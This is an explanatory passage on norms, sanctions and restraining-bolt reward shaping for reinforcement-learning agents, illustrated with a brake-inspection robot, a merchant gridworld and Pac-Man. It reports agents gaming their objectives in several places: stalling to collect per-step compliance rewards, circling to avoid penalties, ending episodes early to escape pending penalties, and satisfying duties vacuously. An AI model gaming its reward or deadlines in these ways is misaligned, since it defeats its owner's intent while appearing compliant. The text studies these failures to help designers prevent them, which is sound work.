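| What follows a missed deadline | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| The duty lapses after one penalty | 10 |
| The same, but the penalty falls 20 steps late | 12.2 |
| The same, but the penalty is immediate and half of violations go unnoticed | 20 |
| The duty persists, with no second deadline or further charge | 10 |
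| The duty persists, with the same penalty every 30 steps until the robot inspects | 2.60 |
| One penalty covers all later missed deadlines, which fall every 30 steps | 38.4 |

In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, Alechina and colleagues apply a sanction for each violation but end the norm immediately afterwards, unless its trigger holds again. A robot that missed its deadline after a brief warning has no further obligation until the next warning. Only one instance of a norm can be in force at a time, so a robot that receives three warnings before its next heavy load receives one sanction for ignoring all of them. The owner can at least detect such cases with the paper's sanction-counting logic, by checking whether some run with at most one sanction contains no inspection.

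The wording of a norm can also determine how often an agent is sanctioned. In N-2APL, an agent incurs one sanction for a missed obligation but a new sanction every time it violates a prohibition. An owner who forbids heavy loads without a fresh inspection can therefore penalize every such load, while an obligation to inspect before the next heavy load yields a single penalty. This doesn't hold in the logic of *Reasoning about Normative Update*, where a violated prohibition, like a missed obligation, ends until something triggers it again.

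Soldà and colleagues keep a maintenance duty, such as staying in quarantine, in force after the first lapse, so someone who breaks quarantine on ten days commits ten violations. In their example, each violation also triggers a duty to pay a fine by the end of the month. Because it is the same duty each time, one payment on the last day settles all ten. Someone who paid on day 3 and broke quarantine again on day 4 would owe a second fine, so paying late costs less. To prevent this, the designer would have to give each day's fine its own label.

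*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* treats repeated violations as separate, so the number of repairs can be compared with the number of violations. If an agent throws a second can, that is a second violation, and picking up one can doesn't repair both. The paper also counts fulfilments against deadlines, so an agent that acts twice before the first deadline has already met the second. This makes sense for a tenant who pays two months' rent in advance, but a robot could also inspect its brakes at two consecutive steps and then skip the inspection due by the next deadline.

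### Whether agents should be free to violate and pay

Regimentation makes most of these calculations unnecessary. Alechina and colleagues represent it as a special sanction and remove every run in which that sanction occurs. They have to assume that at least one run remains, which may be false in a warehouse. If the inspection bay is closed at step 30, the robot has no permitted action.

The owner of a physical system can't delete runs, but could lock the robot's hauling gear from step 31 until the robot has inspected. The robot would then haul at step 30 and inspect at step 31, one step late, because it would lose 10 for each further step without an inspection. Unlike a distant fine, the lock works however heavily the robot discounts the future.

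The argument for allowing violations is that whoever writes a norm can't foresee every situation. Alechina and colleagues describe a reviewer who has a family emergency just before the deadline and should deal with that first, even if it means going on the blacklist. A robot carrying urgent medicine at step 30 might lose 50 by stopping to inspect its brakes. With a fine of 12, it delivers the medicine and pays, whereas a regimented robot stops with the medicine on board. The owner can also learn from the fines, since a robot that often pays may have too tight a deadline. The argument is stronger if the duty persists with a second deadline, because the robot then delivers the medicine and still inspects its brakes soon afterwards.

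The argument against is that a fine works only if it reflects the harm. If a missed inspection causes an expected harm of 40 to people in the warehouse and the fine is 12, the robot will skip the inspection for any gain above 12, even one far smaller than the harm. Paying the fine also doesn't make the brakes safer. Governatori notes in his paper on temporal logic that a duty triggered by a violation need not legally compensate for it.

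Fines also affect agents unequally. *Reasoning about Normative Update*, by Alechina and colleagues, treats fines as reducing an agent's resources, so whether the agent reaches a forbidden state depends on how much it can and will give up. An agent with ample resources can keep violating norms. N-2APL agents don't add small fines together, and one that ranks all its own goals above its obligations may incur every sanction in the system.

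Which argument is stronger depends mainly on whether the owner can estimate the harm and whether anyone can make up for it afterwards, as when a conference finds another reviewer. A fine can't undo an injury. For the brakes, the owner could combine the two methods by fining the robot at step 30 and locking its hauling gear from step 40. The robot could then finish an urgent delivery, but it could not haul for more than ten steps without the overdue inspection.

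## How rewards for compliance teach an agent to stall

So far, the robot has been given every reward and probability and has computed the best policy from them. In practice, designers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to more reward. To train an agent to meet a duty, the designer has to express the duty as a reward. Rewarding the agent whenever it complies, a natural choice, can teach it never to finish its work.

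### The restraining bolt

Owners in the Star Wars films fit droids with restraining bolts to limit what they can do. De Giacomo and colleagues borrowed the name for their method of imposing a rule on a learning agent, which works as follows:

1. The owner writes the rule as a temporal formula about finite runs and sets a reward r for satisfying it.
2. A program turns the formula into a finite automaton, which reads the run step by step and moves between a fixed set of states. It is in an "accepting" state whenever the run so far satisfies the formula.
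3. The agent observes the automaton's state along with everything it could already observe.
4. Whenever a step leaves the automaton in an accepting state, the agent receives r in addition to its usual reward.

The automaton's state gives the agent the part of the history that the rule depends on. In one experiment, an agent played Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The rule required it to clear the columns from left to right. The agent could observe the paddle and the ball but not which bricks were left. It still learned to follow the rule, because the automaton's state showed how far it had got. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that ordinary learning algorithms can find an optimal policy for the combined rewards in this way.

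Now suppose the robot must inspect its brakes after any warning (β) and before the next heavy load (δ). The formula for compliance is G(β → (ρ R ¬δ)), and its automaton has three states:

```
            β without ρ or δ                 δ
 ┌──────┐ ──────────────────► ┌─────────┐ ──────► ┌──────────┐
 │ idle │                     │ pending │         │ violated │
 └──────┘ ◄────────────────── └─────────┘         └──────────┘
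              ρ without δ
```

If a warning comes on during a heavy load, the automaton goes straight from idle to violated. Idle and pending are both accepting states. A run that stopped while the duty was pending would satisfy the formula, because no heavy load would have come yet. The bolt therefore gives the reward r at every step before a violation, whether the robot has inspected its brakes, still has to inspect them, or has never had a warning.

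### Income from duties that are not in force

Neufeld and colleagues prove that this holds for any conditional norm. As long as the trigger never occurs, the automaton is in an accepting state at every step, so vacuous satisfaction, which earlier only went unpunished, is now rewarded at every step. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), where two of the researchers explain the work to a general audience, gives the example of a car that must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. If the bolt rewards the car for satisfying this rule, the car receives the reward on every empty road.

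The income changes the agent's behaviour when finishing the task ends the run. Suppose the robot's shift ends when it delivers its last load, for a reward of 10. If it delivers now, it gets 10 + r. If it keeps the load forever, it gets r/(1 − 0.99) = 100r. The robot therefore never delivers if r is above about 0.101, even if the rule is about brakes and no warning ever comes on. The income would be harmless if all runs were endless, since every run without a violation would earn the same extra r per step.

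Neufeld and colleagues observed this in experiments where agents got stuck in cycles that prolonged their runs, and they call it procrastination. Unlike the robot that postpones an inspection, such an agent postpones its own task and may have no duty to perform at the time.

De Giacomo and colleagues' experiments did not have this problem. Their rules were mostly tasks to complete, and they ended each episode (one training run) as soon as the agent satisfied the rule. Ending episodes this way would not work for a conditional norm, because an agent usually satisfies one from the first step.

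### The merchant who stays among the bandits

Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a merchant who collects resources and takes them to market, where the run ends. The merchant gets a reward of 50 for extracting wood from a tree or ore from a rock, and 100 for each resource it unloads at the market. A norm forbids extracting wood, and a bolt gives the merchant a reward of r for each step in which it complies. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, where it can fight its way out or keep trying to escape, which never works. After 15 failed attempts, the run ends with a penalty of 50.

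They compare three policies:

- **Obey:** fight, extract only ore, and take it to market. The value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- **Disobey:** fight, extract both ore and wood, and take them to market. The value is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- **Stall:** keep trying to escape until the run ends. The value is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Obeying is better than disobeying if r > 50 + 100γ⁶. With γ = 0.9, that means r must be above 103.14. Obeying is better than stalling if the five extra steps of income from stalling are worth less than what the merchant gives up, i.e.:

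r(γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵

This requires r to be below 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions, so the owner can't get the merchant to both obey the norm and finish its task.

However, the calculation assumes that a merchant who takes wood loses r for only one step. Under the paper's definition of the bolt, "never extract wood" stays false once the merchant has extracted some, so the merchant would also lose r at every later step. Obeying is then better than disobeying if r is above 22.01, and any reward between 22.01 and 59.99 works.

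That range exists only because stalling ends after 15 attempts. If the merchant could stall forever, r would have to be below 21.62, and again no reward would work. The table summarizes the three cases.

| What a violation loses | Longest possible stall | To obey, r must be above | To finish, r must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| r for one step | 15 attempts | 103.14 | 59.99 |
| r for all later steps | 15 attempts | 22.01 | 59.99 |
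| r for all later steps | unlimited | 22.01 | 21.62 |

So the impossibility doesn't hold in every case. But an owner who rewards compliance at every step has to find a reward that works, and the range of such rewards depends on how long the agent can stall and may be narrow or empty.

The owner could instead give the reward once, at the end of the run. De Giacomo and colleagues' bolt allows this, because a formula can refer to a marker for the end of an episode. If the merchant received r only on reaching the end without a violation, discounting would give it a reason to finish quickly, and any r above 194.08 would make it obey. But the merchant would learn only at the end whether it had complied, and would have to work out which of its actions mattered. De Giacomo and colleagues sped up learning by giving part of the reward early, as the automaton progressed.

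### Penalizing violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues solve this by penalizing violations instead of rewarding compliance. Their "normative restraining bolt" attaches a penalty to each violation specification, such as the formulas given earlier for each type of duty. Failure therefore leads to a sanction, as in Anderson's definition of obligation. An agent neither gains nor loses anything while its duty is idle or pending, so a longer run brings no extra reward. In the merchant example, stalling is now worth −10.3 and obeying is worth 75.4. Any penalty above 103.14 for extracting wood makes the merchant both obey and finish.

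Since a violation specification stays true after the first violation, the bolt would penalize the agent at every later step, even after the agent had stopped violating the duty. Neufeld and colleagues prevent this by resetting the automaton. It returns to its initial state after a violation of a punctual or achievement duty. After a violation of a maintenance duty, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, so the agent is penalized for each step the violation lasts.

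Resetting the robot's achievement duty makes the duty lapse after one penalty. An owner who wants an overdue inspection to stay due could instead send the automaton back to "pending", so that every further heavy load brings another penalty.

Resets also give an agent a reason to behave well after its first violation. In one experiment, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5 for entering one. If bandits attacked it there, it had to hand over its goods instead of fighting, with a penalty of 120 for failing to. The merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area, but it handed over its goods and then went around the second. Neufeld and colleagues note that without resets, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because it would have been incurring the penalty anyway.

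They also tested an achievement duty, which imposed a penalty of 50 if the merchant did not reach the market between leaving home and sundown. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant took a shorter and less profitable route and arrived in time.

This shows that a penalty can make a learning agent hurry, but the merchant's duty was easier because the merchant already earns most of its reward at the market, so the penalty only had to change its route. The robot earns nothing by inspecting its brakes. Under a normative bolt it also loses nothing while the duty is pending, so it still waits until the last step at which an inspection counts.

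### Calculating the penalties

Neufeld and colleagues originally set the penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaced this with a calculation based on multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). The owner ranks the norms, and the method treats each one as a separate objective. It computes the policies that are optimal for some combination of penalties, then selects those that violate the top norm least, breaking ties by violations of the next norm. Finally, it finds the smallest penalties that make the selected policy optimal.

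For the two norms about danger and bandits, the method set penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, a little more than half the 5 and 120 set by hand. When the merchant's top priority was to reach the market before sundown and its second was to avoid danger, the penalties were 15.5 for missing sundown and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm has the smaller penalty because a penalty only needs to outweigh what the agent would gain from a violation. The merchant already had reasons to reach the market, and the dangerous route had more resources to collect.

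The method needs a lot of computation. Even on a small map, finding the penalties for those two norms took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

Neufeld and colleagues also prove that if the norms don't conflict, the resulting policy minimizes the discounted count of violations of each one. Discounting lets an agent satisfy this guarantee partly by postponing its violations. With γ = 0.9, a violation seven steps from now counts for 0.48 of an immediate one, so the agent may commit two violations then to avoid one now.

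The experiments also show that penalties can cause a different kind of stalling. The only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. When avoiding danger was the merchant's only norm, it circled near its home until the episode timed out. It earned nothing this way, but it avoided the penalty. In the experiment with bandits, the researchers prevented this by forcing the merchant to keep moving towards the market. In the other experiment, the duty to arrive before sundown prevented it, so the merchant went through the first dangerous area and avoided the second. Deadlines can therefore prevent stalling, although agents can also game them.

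Alcaraz avoids setting penalties by ranking violations above reward. The agent learns separate estimates of violations and reward for every action, and the owner can set how many expected violations are acceptable. Ranking removes the risk of a penalty that is too small, but the agent still has a reason to wait. Hauling until step 30 and inspecting immediately both lead to zero violations, so the robot chooses the option with more reward, which is hauling until step 30.

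A strict ranking can also stop an agent from doing anything useful. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, the car never leaves.

In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) compares the versions of the bolt and adds one that permits a violation when the human values behind the norms justify it. This gives an agent more freedom to handle situations the owner did not foresee, but the owner must also specify those values.

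### Pac-Man and a deadline under the agent's control

The merchant's world is small enough for the agent to store a value for every action in every state. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler tested normative bolts in Pac-Man, where neural networks must estimate these values or choose the actions directly. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each of 55 food pellets, 200 for each ghost it eats while the ghosts are scared, and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step, and 500 if a ghost eats it.

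One norm, called "hungry", is an achievement duty that requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost between the start of the game and the moment its score reaches 100. The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly in small steps. They trained 20 policies for each setting and had each play 10,000 games.

| Algorithm | Violations per game without the norm | With the norm | Games won without the norm | With the norm |
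|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.727 | 0.056 | 85% | 83% |
| DQN | 0.647 | 0.121 | 84% | 82% |

The penalty prevented most violations with little loss in play. But Pac-Man controls when this deadline arrives, because its score rises only if it eats something. It could keep the score below 100 forever and never violate the duty.

The agents trained on this norm alone evidently didn't do that in most games, since they won more than 80% of them and Pac-Man can't win without eating all the pellets, which takes its score past 100. The study did not test why they let the deadline arrive, but the rewards may explain it. Stalling loses 1 per step and gives up the pellets and the winning bonus, while meeting the duty earns 200. The robot that refuses heavy loads has the opposite incentives.

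Eating a ghost also takes Pac-Man's score past 100 in almost any position, so the required condition and the deadline usually occur at the same step. This is an example of the ambiguity about acting at the deadline itself. Under the violation formula for achievement duties, acting at that step is too late, but the trained agents had so few violations that the program presumably registers the eaten ghost before the new score.

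The results were less clear when "hungry" conflicted with a lower-ranked norm against eating ghosts. The PPO agents handled the conflict well, violating "hungry" in about 4% of games and eating an average of 1.03 ghosts, close to the minimum of one. The DQN agents violated "hungry" in 41% of games, ate 0.09 ghosts per game and won 18% of the time.

In at least half of the DQN games, then, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor reached a score of 100. It satisfied the duty vacuously because the deadline never came, so a count of violations alone would record all those games as compliant. The figures don't show whether Pac-Man was stalling or whether ghosts ate it early. When the researchers added a duty to pause for a turn after eating a ghost, the DQN agents' win rate rose to 77%, which suggests that the earlier result came from unreliable training rather than a stable strategy of avoiding the deadline.

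The researchers also trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of a prepared list of features. With "hungry" alone, violations fell from 0.714 to 0.139 per game, although the win rate was only 65%. On the norm sets that combined "hungry" with the ban on eating ghosts, training failed to produce agents that played well. The researchers blame the delay in the penalty for not eating a ghost, which comes only when the score reaches 100, whereas the penalty for eating one is immediate. The researchers hope to adapt the technique of giving rewards early so that it works with norms, but expect this to take considerable changes.

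They also chose their penalties by search, because the 2025 method for calculating them was infeasible for a game of this size. They ran 100 trials for each norm set, with penalties between 50 and 5,000.

### When the formula is the task

Designers also use temporal formulas to state an agent's main task, such as visiting two places in turn forever. In that case they intend to reward compliance, and they have to decide how to discount the reward.

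The usual way to reward an agent over endless runs is to build an automaton that accepts a run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often, and to give the agent a reward of 1 for each visit. But *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) shows that, under ordinary discounting, the agent can prefer a quick policy to a reliable one.

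Their example can be adapted to a robot whose only task is to inspect its brakes infinitely often. It can choose between two bays for good:

- Bay A always works, and the robot completes an inspection there every two steps.
- Bay B allows an inspection at every step, but there is a 1% chance that it wrecks the robot on arrival, before any inspection.

With γ = 0.99, bay A is worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) = 50.25. Bay B is worth 0.99/(1 − γ) = 99. The robot chooses B, although only A is certain to fulfil the task. It would still choose B if the chance of surviving were only 51%.

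Voloshin and colleagues' solution is "eventual discounting", which discounts each visit to an accepting state according to how many such visits came before it, regardless of how many steps the agent takes. The first inspection is worth 1, the next γ, and so on. Bay A is now worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100 and bay B is worth 99, so the robot chooses A.

They also prove a bound for the general case. The policy that is optimal under eventual discounting satisfies the formula with a probability that falls short of the best possible one by at most:

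2 log(1/γ) × O

Here O is the largest average number of visits to accepting states that any policy makes in runs that fail. If O is 5 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall is at most about 0.10. In the example, a wrecked robot makes no visits, so O is 0 and the chosen policy is as reliable as possible.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, likewise make the discount depend on the state. They count visits to accepting states and evaluate the trained policies with a model checker, which computes the probability that a policy satisfies the formula. This check is useful for any agent that might be stalling, because its training reward doesn't directly give this probability.

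### What eventual discounting does to earliness

Eventual discounting removes the bias towards quick policies by removing any incentive to finish early. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL* that, for a task like "eventually ρ", this method gives the same return to every policy that achieves ρ, however long it takes.

The next table shows this for a robot whose only task is to inspect once, with a discount factor of 0.99 throughout. After the inspection, the automaton stays in an accepting state and the robot receives a reward of 1 per step. The last column uses a logic called discounted LTL.

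| Step of the inspection | Ordinary discounting | Eventual discounting | Discounted LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 30 | 73.97 | 100 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 100 | 0.00004 |
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under eventual discounting, the robot can't use these values to decide when to act. At every step, inspecting now is worth 100, and so is waiting a step and inspecting later. If the robot breaks every tie by waiting, it never inspects and ends up with 0. This is the procrastination paradox again, in an agent that learns values instead of proving theorems. Voloshin and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because it applies to policies that achieve the highest return and this one doesn't. But a designer who extracts a policy from the learned values has to make sure it doesn't always break ties by waiting.

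If hauling also earns a reward, the agent is no longer indifferent to waiting but prefers it. Each step of delay reduces the loss from the inspection and leaves the credit for it unchanged, so again there is no best time to inspect.

Jackermeier and Abate therefore return to discounting every step. They accept that this may slightly lower the probability of satisfying the formula, in order to get policies that finish sooner. The reduction may often be small in practice, but the example with two bays shows that ordinary discounting can lead to a policy that fails nearly half the time. Eventual discounting is better for someone who cares mainly that the robot inspects at all, and adding a deadline restores the pressure to be early.

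### Putting earliness into the formula

Discounted LTL, which Almagor, Boker and Kupferman proposed, makes promptness part of what the formula means. Instead of being true or false, a formula has a value between 0 and 1. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study how agents can learn to maximize this value. With a discount factor λ for the formula, the two basic operators work as follows:

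- F_λ ρ is worth λⁿ if ρ first holds at step n, and 0 if it never holds.
- G_λ ρ is worth 1 − λⁿ if ρ first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails.

An agent that maximizes F_λ ρ brings about ρ as soon as it can. An agent that is rewarded for keeping ρ true, but can't do so forever, delays the failure as long as possible. For recurring duties such as inspections, the owner can use G F with a separate discount factor for each operator. These factors set how strongly the agent favours short intervals between inspections and how much inspections in the distant future matter. Without discounting, G F requires only that inspections happen infinitely often, so the intervals between them can grow without limit.

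Combining formulas can bring back the delay. The value of "A and B" is the lower of their two values. Suppose the robot must eventually inspect but also always keep hauling, and it can't do both at once. If it inspects at step n, the first part is worth λⁿ and the second 1 − λⁿ. The lower of these is highest when they are about equal, which is at step 69 for λ = 0.99 and step 693 for λ = 0.999. Unlike under plain "eventually", the robot has a best time to inspect, but the owner may not have realized that λ sets it.

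Discounting also makes the goal learnable. Alur and colleagues describe an agent that must stay in a safe state and has two actions. One is safe, and the other has a tiny chance of taking the agent out of the safe state permanently. No fixed number of trials is enough to tell them apart unless the agent knows in advance how small that chance might be, so no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for every plain LTL formula after a bounded number of mistakes. Such algorithms do exist for discounted LTL, because a failure in the distant future barely lowers the value and choosing the wrong action therefore does little harm. For worn brakes, however, an accident at step 5,000 is as bad as one at step 5, and a formula that gives the later accident little weight is easier to learn but further from what the owner wants.

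If the operators in a formula have different discount factors, an optimal policy may also need infinite memory. If they all share one discount factor, finite memory is enough, and the formula can be converted into ordinary discounted rewards.

### The end of an episode as a hidden deadline

Runs are endless only in theory. De Giacomo and colleagues, for instance, ended every episode after a maximum number of actions to avoid infinite loops. Such a limit acts as a deadline that is not part of the duty.

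Suppose the owner trains the robot to "inspect eventually" in episodes of 1,000 steps, numbered 0 to 999, and penalizes it at the end of any episode without an inspection. This changes the duty to "inspect by step 999", and if the penalty is above 10, the robot learns to inspect at step 999. Wording the duty as "infinitely often" makes no difference because, as Alur and colleagues note, G F ρ and F G ρ both mean only that ρ holds at the last step of a finite run. If the owner then puts the robot to work in a warehouse that never closes, the robot has learned to wait for a last step that never comes.

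The end of an episode can also cancel a deadline. If the robot has 30 steps to respond to a warning and the episode ends first, the normative bolt never applies the penalty. The robot can therefore ignore any warning in the last 30 steps, which make up 3% of a 1,000-step episode and 30% of a 100-step one. A robot that can end the episode itself can escape any pending penalty, so a bolt that penalizes violations may encourage an agent to end episodes early, just as one that rewards compliance encourages it to prolong them.

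To close this gap, the owner can add the end of the episode to the deadline condition:

F(β ∧ (¬ρ U (δ ∨ end)))

This applies the earlier Final Deadline assumption to training, and it has the same drawback. A robot warned at the last step incurs a penalty even though it had no time to inspect.

The robot's state also has to include how much of the episode is left. The automaton for "inspect within 30 steps" counts the steps, so a bolt with that formula adds the time left before the deadline to the state. But if no formula mentions the end of the episode, no automaton counts the steps towards it. The same observations then have very different values at different times. With 97 steps to go, the robot can earn a discounted 623 by hauling, and with 3 steps to go only 29.7. If its state doesn't distinguish these situations, it learns some average of the two values, which is wrong for both.

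Hiding the time left has an even larger effect on the inspection. If the robot can't see the time left and always acts the same way in the same state, it must either inspect at step 0 or never inspect. Inspecting at step 0 loses 10. A penalty P at step 999 is discounted to P × 0.99⁹⁹⁹ at step 0, so P would have to be above about 229,000 to make the robot inspect. If the robot can see the time left, any penalty above 10 is enough, though the robot then waits until the last step.

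The right remedy depends on why the episode ends. If the robot's real shifts last 1,000 steps, its state should include the time left, and the owner should set a separate, earlier deadline for the inspection. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the robot shouldn't learn to plan around it. The learning algorithm can treat the cut-off as an interruption by adding the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped, instead of assuming that nothing follows. In this case too, the inspection deadline has to come from the duty itself.
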